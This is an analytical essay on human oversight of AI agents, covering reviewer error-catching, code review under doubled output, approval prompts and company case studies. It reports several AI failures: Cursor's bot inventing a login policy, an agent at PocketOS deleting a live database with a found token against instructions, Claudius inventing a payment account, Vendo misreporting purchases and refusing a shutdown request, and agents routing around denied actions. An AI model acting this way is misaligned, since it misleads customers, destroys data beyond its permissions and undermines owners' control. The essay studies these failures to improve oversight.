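Whether reviewers catch errors depends a lot on who they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that fit their own work, whereas five of the nine had used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the general public.

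This is a good reason to think that a developer would catch more than Anthropic's 13.6% of errors in her own project. But the radiologists' results show that it doesn't justify assuming she would catch 90%. The finance and HR managers in the "AI employee" experiment were also familiar with budgets and job descriptions, yet those whose companies listed agents on a chart missed most of the planted errors.

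Reviewers may also be unaware of what they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output sometimes contained defects with no visible symptom. Participants who missed them were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

Real errors are harder to study than planted ones, since nobody has a full list. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded the errors that came to light in three experiments run by a person and a team of agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, called cogs. The other agents found many of the rest by reading code and logs, but human inspection could show whether the results made physical sense. A reviewer who catches a small share of the errors can therefore still be useful if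 they are the kind that the agents miss.

Some evidence suggests that people don't copy AI output wholesale in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

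### Does supervising an agent wear away the skill it needs?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on, so they are less prepared to step in when it fails. A support worker at the shop who used to decide forty refunds a day, and knew what a suspicious claim looked like, may no longer recognise one after a year of approving the agent's summaries.

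Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents. They describe a user who has her own goal to pursue while she watches an agent that produces text faster than she can read it. Within a single session, she can lose track of what it has done and why, and her approvals can become automatic. Over time, she also loses skill in the underlying work, or never acquires it if she is new.

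Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", but the studies they cite give this only limited support. Their most relevant evidence on lost skill is a 2025 observational study of doctors at several centres, which reported a risk of deskilling in colonoscopy after exposure to AI. Because the study was observational, other changes could have contributed to the result. They also cite lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people weren't supervising an agent, and connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches.

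Mitchell and colleagues report that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests leave something out.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to evaluate a page, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. We don't yet know whether people's judgement declines over months of supervising agents. There is better evidence that it declines within a session, although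 Anthropic's experiment leaves some doubt about the cause.

They also warn that weak oversight could feed back into training. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good work, an agent could learn to write confident, skimmable plans that tired people accept. This risk is plausible, but they don't report observing it.

### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The company reached the target in April 2026.

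| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company also had more active developers, so its total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests to handle.

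The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The percentages therefore don't show that reviewers stopped trying. People seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the extra work went through without it. The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

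He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or AI reviewers may have replaced it adequately. Alternatively, the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss many defects, as well as incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

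Reviewers did not neglect individual AI-written pull requests, either. Compared with other work by the same author in the same month, these pull requests were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The strain came from the number of pull requests. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the faster output but not the change in review.

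These results come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The evidence from public code is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes to open-source AI projects less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The review rate was much lower, below 30%, for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

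### Fewer prompts, and better ones

The best-supported remedy is to ask people to approve fewer actions. Users who get too many prompts often switch them off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that permanent approval reduces fatigue but also widens what the agent may do without anyone noticing.

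Asking less often won't be enough, though. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline in Anthropic's experiment, eliminating it would raise the testers' catch rate only to about 17%. People also need enough information in the prompt to judge the action, such as that a command will permanently delete 2,000 customer records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that consequences and reversibility shape software practitioners' decisions, and suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone.

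Suppose the shop's supervisor gets 1,000 refund requests to approve each month, and ten are wrong. A program approves the 900 in which the order, amount and card all match, including one wrong refund. The supervisor then has ten times as long for each of the remaining 100 requests, and 9% of them are wrong, up from 1%. If her catch rate rises from 20% to 60%, she stops about five wrong refunds a month instead of two. If she finishes early instead and her catch rate stays at 20%, she stops slightly fewer than two.

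Withholding some of a system's answers can also change which errors people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using a system that withholds its answer in some cases. Withholding answers reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives). A deployer that hides an agent's doubtful recommendations should therefore check which errors become more common.

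### Making people think first

A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that making people think about a decision can reduce overreliance on AI. People may like systems that do this less. In the shop, the supervisor could record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, as the medical experts did with their tissue samples. That takes longer, so the shop might reserve it for large refunds.

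In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. An approval form that takes one click to accept but a written explanation to refuse would also tempt people to accept errors. The shop could ask for a short reason for both approvals and refusals.

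Beck and colleagues also found that performance bonuses had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. One experiment isn't enough reason for a shop to hire only sceptics, but it could avoid giving all the reviewing to the person most enthusiastic about the agent.

### Planted tests, practice and the power to refuse

The shop can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did. Airport security has long used this method, projecting images of threats into X-rays of baggage. The shop might add ten wrong refunds a month to the supervisor's queue, with a safeguard that blocks payment if she approves them. If she catches six, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the shop would need several months of results before drawing conclusions. It could then replace the assumed accuracy in its escalation threshold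 with the measured one.

Planting errors shows how well people review, but doesn't by itself make them better at it. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend such tests, warn that companies could use the results to monitor and judge workers. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training.

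Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. Limits on session length make sense because the catch rate falls in long sessions, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. The case for practice rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument and on evidence that skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial in which practice made people better at supervising agents, but practice is easy enough to try. The shop's support staff could decide one batch of refunds a month without seeing the agent's answers, which would also show the shop where their decisions differ from the agent's.

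Practice matters most for new staff. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* worries about call centres for the same reason GitLab worries about junior engineers. A consultant in the same article says reviewers need the authority to stop a decision without penalty, because otherwise nobody will use it. Both are opinions, though the second is hard to dispute, because if the shop judges its supervisor by how quickly she clears her queue, every refusal counts against her.

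A supervisor's refusal must also cover other ways of doing the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a person denies a request, which can seriously breach the user's trust if she thought she had refused the action itself. If the supervisor refuses a $300 refund, the payment software should also stop the agent from sending it as two payments of $150.

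## What happened when companies gave agents too much or too little?

In the imaginary shop, a supervisor may approve the wrong refund. The owner may also choose a poor success criterion, provide no way for exceptions to reach a person, give the agent too much access, or pick a model that can't do the job. Real companies have had all of these problems. Most of the five cases below involve more than one, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered most.

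| Case | Agent's task | Main aim | Where exceptions went | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna, 2024–25 | Answering customers' requests | Lower costs | To human staff, many of them outsourced | Criterion |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Answering simple phone queries | Fewer calls for staff | To a call centre that was about to lose 45 jobs | Criterion |
| Cursor, April 2025 | Answering support emails | Unclear | To nobody, in the case that became public | Exception route |
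| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine programming task | Finishing the task | To the developer, if the agent asked | Permissions |
| Project Vend, 2025 | Running a small shop | Profit | To whichever staff noticed a problem | Competence |

### Klarna put cost first

By May 2024, an assistant built on OpenAI's technology was helping with two thirds of customer service requests at Klarna, a buy now, pay later company, and doing the work of 700 full-time staff, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million. The figure of 700 measures the assistant's workload, not dismissals. Klarna's headcount did fall by 22% to 3,500, but mostly through attrition, Fortune (2024) reported.

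*Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that Klarna's results were at first better than those of its earlier, all-human service. But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

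Klarna then began testing a group of remote employees, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a person. The change was narrower than the sharp reversal EMARKETER described. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the new workers were meant to replace "the few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna already outsourced, so people had been answering customers all along. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from these freelancers, the company still wasn't replacing employees who left.

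Siemiatkowski's own explanation suggests that the problem was the criterion Klarna used to judge success. Klarna could easily measure what a request cost, but not whether the customer was satisfied, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the unmeasured part of a job will be neglected. His remark doesn't show how far quality fell, though, or whether it fell in the requests that the assistant answered or in those that reached outsourced staff. A company that picks human contractors mainly on price could also end up with lower quality.

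### A bank cut the staff who took the remaining calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. A spokesman told Cyber Daily that the bot was meant to automate simple queries (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025). The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Staff instead said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal because the bank wouldn't be open about call volumes.

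In August the bank reversed the cuts. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The Market Online reported that the bank apologised, began reviewing its internal processes and let the affected staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers used to make 40,000 calls a week and now make 43,000. If the bot handles 2,000 of them, the staff answer 41,000, which is 2,000 fewer than they would without the bot but 1,000 more than before.

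The cut looks large even by the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week, which is about nine calls a day for each of the 45 people. If a worker answers 30 calls a day, the bot had taken over the work of roughly 13 people, or fewer if it took the shortest calls. This is only a rough check, because the 45 may have had other duties.

The number of calls a bot removes is a poor guide to how many people to keep, because the staff have to handle the calls that remain. None of this shows that the bot answered its own calls badly. The bank could have kept the 45 people for a few months and counted the calls they still took.

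### Cursor's bot invented a policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a programming tool, found that switching devices logged them out. When users contacted support, "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. The story spread quickly among developers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

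Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, said the usage policy given by the company's support bot did not exist, and blamed a bug in how Cursor managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

The model's invention of a policy was a failure of competence. But companies already knew that language models make things up, and Cursor let one answer customers' questions about company policy without a person checking its replies. The logouts were a typical exception because no existing policy explained them. A confidence threshold might not have helped, since a model can state an invented policy as confidently as a real one. It would have been safer to use a fixed rule that let the bot cite a policy only by linking to the page where Cursor had published it, and sent every other policy question to a person.

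The reply also made the bug harder to find. A customer who believes the logouts are deliberate has no reason to report them again, and a company that counts closed tickets would record a success. Some users complained that Cursor hadn't been open about using a bot. If they had known a bot wrote the answer, they might have doubted it sooner.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from customers. The agent hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, assuming that this would affect only the test system. The deletion wiped the company's live database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in LatestLY's *AI Goes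 Rogue!* (2026).

The agent did this with a long-lived access token that it had found on a developer's machine. The token worked across the whole account, according to *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) by Railway, the hosting company. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, destroyed them immediately. Railway had reason to know this was risky. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

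Railway later recovered the database with all of PocketOS's data, Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog. Railway also changed the API so that deletions made by programs can now be undone for 48 hours too.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed, had broken its instructions and "should have asked you first". This was right, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. The agent's actions are better established. It lacked information, didn't ask for it, and acted on an assumption, much as models often did in HiL-Bench.

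A more careful model would probably have stopped, but permissions still seem the bigger fault, because a buggy script with the same token could have done the same damage. Crane objected that Railway's API had no confirmation step, such as typing "DELETE", but an agent can do that as easily as a person can. An approval prompt to a developer might have worked better, though the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. A 48-hour undo lets people reverse a mistake that nobody spotted in advance.

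### Claude runs a shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude could choose the stock, set prices and chat with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, stated a success criterion more clearly than most deployers do. They told the agent to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

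The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and went by the name Claudius, lost money anyway. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.
- For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.
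- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

Anthropic thought that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers, and that it lacked proper business tools. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, showed it what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

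Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But this agent approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts did. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

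The main problem in the first phase was the agent's competence, since its aim was clear but it didn't pursue it well. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures in the same phase, and its staff had also grown tired of haggling. Anthropic ranks the procedures it forced the agent to follow among the most effective changes, which suggests that part of the first agent's problem was a lack of rules that any new shop assistant would get.

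People still had to correct the agents' bad decisions outside routine work. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and backed off when someone pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone. Neither agent had asked for advice. Customers caught these mistakes because they were reading the messages and happened to know the rules.

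In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and large, unnecessary orders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, which limits how much Luna's mistakes can harm them.

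Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that he doubted people could run the vending machine much better than the agent now does, but he gave no profit figures. Another Andon agent, Vendo, was less impressive in a test at Fortune, where about 25 editors and reporters asked it to buy things for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

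Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. If the journalist had no authority over it, refusing to shut down may have been correct. But the request should still have reached a human, and the owner needs a way to stop an agent whether or not the agent agrees.

### Passing on the right share of the work

In these cases, exceptions mostly reached people late or by luck. Some companies report better results, though their figures are hard to interpret. Truell said in December 2025 that Cursor's internal AI help desk handles 80% of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). Presumably people deal with the rest. This is an easier setting than the one where Cursor's customer bot failed, because an employee who gets a strange answer can ask a colleague. But "handles" may mean that the agent solved the problem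 or only that it closed the ticket, and the difference matters as much here as in the refund shop.

Project Vend had a firmer rule for purchases. Claudius couldn't pay suppliers, so it always had to check with a person before buying anything. This kept the shop's money under human control. Because the rule applied in both phases, it can't explain why the second went better than the first.

Companies can also give an agent too little freedom. In some of the projects that Teradata paused, governance cancelled out the efficiency gains.

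Suppose a support worker at the refund shop needs eight minutes to handle a refund herself. The shop gives the work to an agent but has her review every decision, and she has to redo one in five from scratch. Redoing them adds an average of 1.6 minutes per refund.

| Time to review one refund | Average human time per refund | Change from eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 43% less |
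| 5 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 18% less |
| 7 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 8% more |

The shop loses time once a review takes more than 6.4 minutes, and it also has to pay for the agent. A careful review can easily take that long if the worker has to open the order, read the conversation and check the policy again. If she reviewed only a quarter of the refunds, even seven-minute reviews would average about two minutes per refund. But more of the agent's errors would reach customers, so the saving is worthwhile only if the shop picks the right refunds to review.

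### What executives report

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between May and June 2026. The survey report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations.

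Yet only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of profit). The year before, 39% had reported an effect on EBIT (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025).

The 40% figure covers agents at large organisations, while the 37% figure covers organisations of every size and all uses of AI, including chatbots. Together, they don't show that large companies adopted agents and gained nothing.

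The overall share would also have changed little if agents had helped. Large organisations supplied 36% of the respondents, so a rise of 13 percentage points among them is less than five points of the whole sample. If a third of those newly scaling agents had seen their first effect on profit, they would account for less than two points of the 37%. Random variation between two surveys of this size can easily hide a change that small. The question also covered only whether AI had any effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would give the same answer in both years.

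The survey is more informative about whether forecasts came true. In 2025, 32% of respondents from organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. Commonwealth Bank's managers were evidently not the only ones who expected too much, although some companies may only have postponed their cuts. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has since risen to 39%.

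### Why neither kind of evidence shows cause

Tinkoff and colleagues compare ordinary respondents with 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's profit to AI and call its value significant. The high performers were more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 92 high performers.

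But good oversight may not be the reason for the profit. A company that earns money from AI can afford to redesign its workflows and train reviewers, and a well-run company may be good at both overseeing AI and profiting from it. Measurement could also explain part of the link. High performers were twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring what AI achieves, and a company without one may have no basis for crediting AI with 5% of its profit, even if AI contributed that much.

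Each respondent also reported both the practices and the result. Of the 1,490 respondents who rated AI's effect on their own work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers, and some of them had presumably approved the spending. Answers to at least one question varied with seniority, as 31% of this group reported strains from AI such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47% of those below them. McKinsey also sells advice on the kind of transformation its report recommends.

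News reports favor dramatic failures, such as a support bot inventing a login policy, over ordinary ones, such as a bot performing slightly worse than the staff it replaced. Reports of successes usually come from the company's own executives. Pan and colleagues' study of agents in production, unlike the news, mostly leaves out failures.

Counting published failures doesn't show whether support bots make fewer serious mistakes when they can transfer customers to a person. Suppose ten support bots make the news for serious mistakes, and eight of them had no way to transfer customers. If 80% of all support bots also lack one, then bots with and without it make the news at the same rate. Comparing those rates requires knowing how many of the bots that never made the news could transfer customers.

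The first account of an incident may also be wrong, or come from someone with a stake in it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, mentions "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered everything. Crane had a reason to blame his suppliers, and Railway had a reason to emphasise the recovery and its new undo feature. The Australian union and the bank disagreed about the calls during a legal dispute. Anthropic published its agent's failures in unusual detail, but it sells the model, and amusing failures in a shop do it little harm.

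A company can learn more about what causes its results by changing one thing at a time for a random share of its cases. Klarna could have sent a random tenth of requests straight to trained employees and the rest to its assistant, then compared the costs, the complaints and the number of customers who had to write again. Klarna would have learned how much quality it was giving up for the money it saved. The results would help other companies only if Klarna had promised, before seeing them, to publish them.

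## How often do people step in, and is it falling?

News reports describe times when a person stepped in too late, but not the millions of ordinary sessions. The companies that sell agents have records of those sessions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures from theirs.

People can step in less often per request but more often per year. Suppose the refund shop's staff step in on 20% of 1,000 requests one year and on 8% of 5,000 requests the next. The rate per request has fallen by more than half, but the number of times staff step in has doubled from 200 to 400.

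### Single actions and whole sessions

Anthropic drew on two sources for its February 2026 study of agents in use. One was its API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. The company could examine individual tool calls there, such as looking up an order or sending an email, but couldn't link them into sessions. The other was Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, but only for one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Programming also made up nearly half of the tool calls on the API.

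Claude itself classified the data, including how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying records, so Claude's mistakes carry over into the results.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because a hand check found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be moderating a message written by a person who isn't supervising it. However, a customer's staff may review the work later, which Anthropic can't see.

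The figure also describes actions rather than agents. If 99 small agents make ten supervised calls each and one large agent makes 1,000 unsupervised calls, people supervise 99% of the agents but only about half of the calls.

People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Involvement was lower on complex tasks because they can take hundreds of steps, and people don't want to approve each one. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared to be irreversible, so most of the calls made without a person involved could probably be undone. Anthropic has published this breakdown for only one period, so it doesn't show whether involvement is rising or falling.

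### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The Claude Code sessions show how people's habits differ with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

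These numbers are consistent if people approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often as they gain experience. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns, each with five actions that would normally need approval. A newcomer who approves every action by hand answers 500 prompts and interrupts five times. An experienced user with automatic approval answers no prompts and interrupts nine times. Overall, the experienced user steps in far less often, even though her interruption rate is almost twice as high.

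Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, and the 500 clicks may not have protected the newcomer much, since the paid testers approved so many dangerous commands. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also have happened simply because people found the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

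The comparison is also between different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent or were nervous about letting it run had probably stopped using it long before then.

The number of interruptions overstates how often people caught the agent making a mistake. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14% the person already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone.

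Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can partly detect its own uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### A falling rate inside Anthropic

The clearest drop is among Anthropic's own staff, who stepped in an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

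Interventions per session fell by 39%. But an engineer who went from ten sessions a day to seventeen would step in slightly more often overall, 56 times a day instead of 54. She may well run more sessions, because agents that need less help are easier to run side by side. The later study of Anthropic's workforce is consistent with this, since directing and supervising AI took up a growing share of employees' sessions.

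Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the rate at which the company's staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude had been falling for a year, even on open-ended tasks where the engineer didn't know what the answer would look like. Claude's success rate on those open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

These two signs of progress overlap. Another copy of Claude judged each session, and it counted a session as a success only if the agent did the work without needing corrections. If staff became less inclined to correct the agent, perhaps because they were busy with five others, the measured success rate could rise without any change in the work. This probably doesn't explain all of the 50-point gain, which is too large.

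### Longer tasks and more agents per person

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports usage data for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. It compares people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two as paid contractors. The paper doesn't report how often people intervened, but it does show how much work people hand over at a time.

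In December 2025, 2.1% of active personal users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request that would have taken an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. A language model estimated these times from a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

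This figure counts people who sent at least one eight-hour task, so it can rise simply because people send more requests. If 1% of all requests were eight-hour tasks, someone who sent two requests would have a 2% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sent thirty would have a 26% chance. Fifteenfold growth in requests per person could therefore produce the whole increase. Requests per person probably didn't grow that much, so people very likely did start delegating larger tasks, but by less than the twelvefold rise suggests.

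Running several agents at once is still unusual outside OpenAI:

| Account type | Never ran two agents at once in the week studied |
|---|---|
| Personal | 63.9% |
| Business | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more agents at once at some point that week. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, but employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day supervising 71 hours of work would have less than seven minutes for each hour of it, so they couldn't follow every step and would have to choose which agents to check.

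People still come back to the agent after handing over a task. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues conclude that users ask for the largest piece first and then refine it.

People now do some of that explaining once instead of every time. Codex users can call on "skills", reusable packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. The share of weekly users who did so rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills come from OpenAI, while others contain a team's own writing standards or procedures. A team that uses the second kind still sets its own success criteria but no longer repeats them for each task.

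### How far delegation has gone in AI research

AI companies delegate more of their own research to agents than most companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in its research organisation did an average of 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Use varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes most of the researchers as using agents sparingly and hesitantly.

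Over the previous six months, people at OpenAI had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A large minority of these tasks succeeded without intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks and those whose outcome a classifier couldn't determine. It also doesn't show whether each intervention was necessary, since a researcher may have stepped in to rescue the task or only because she had changed her mind. OpenAI pooled the months, so the figure doesn't show whether interventions became less common.

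Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates what share of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

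By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. The rise at AL4 is good evidence that people give less detailed direction, but not that they have stopped choosing the goal, because somebody still writes the prompt at that level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and that it acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

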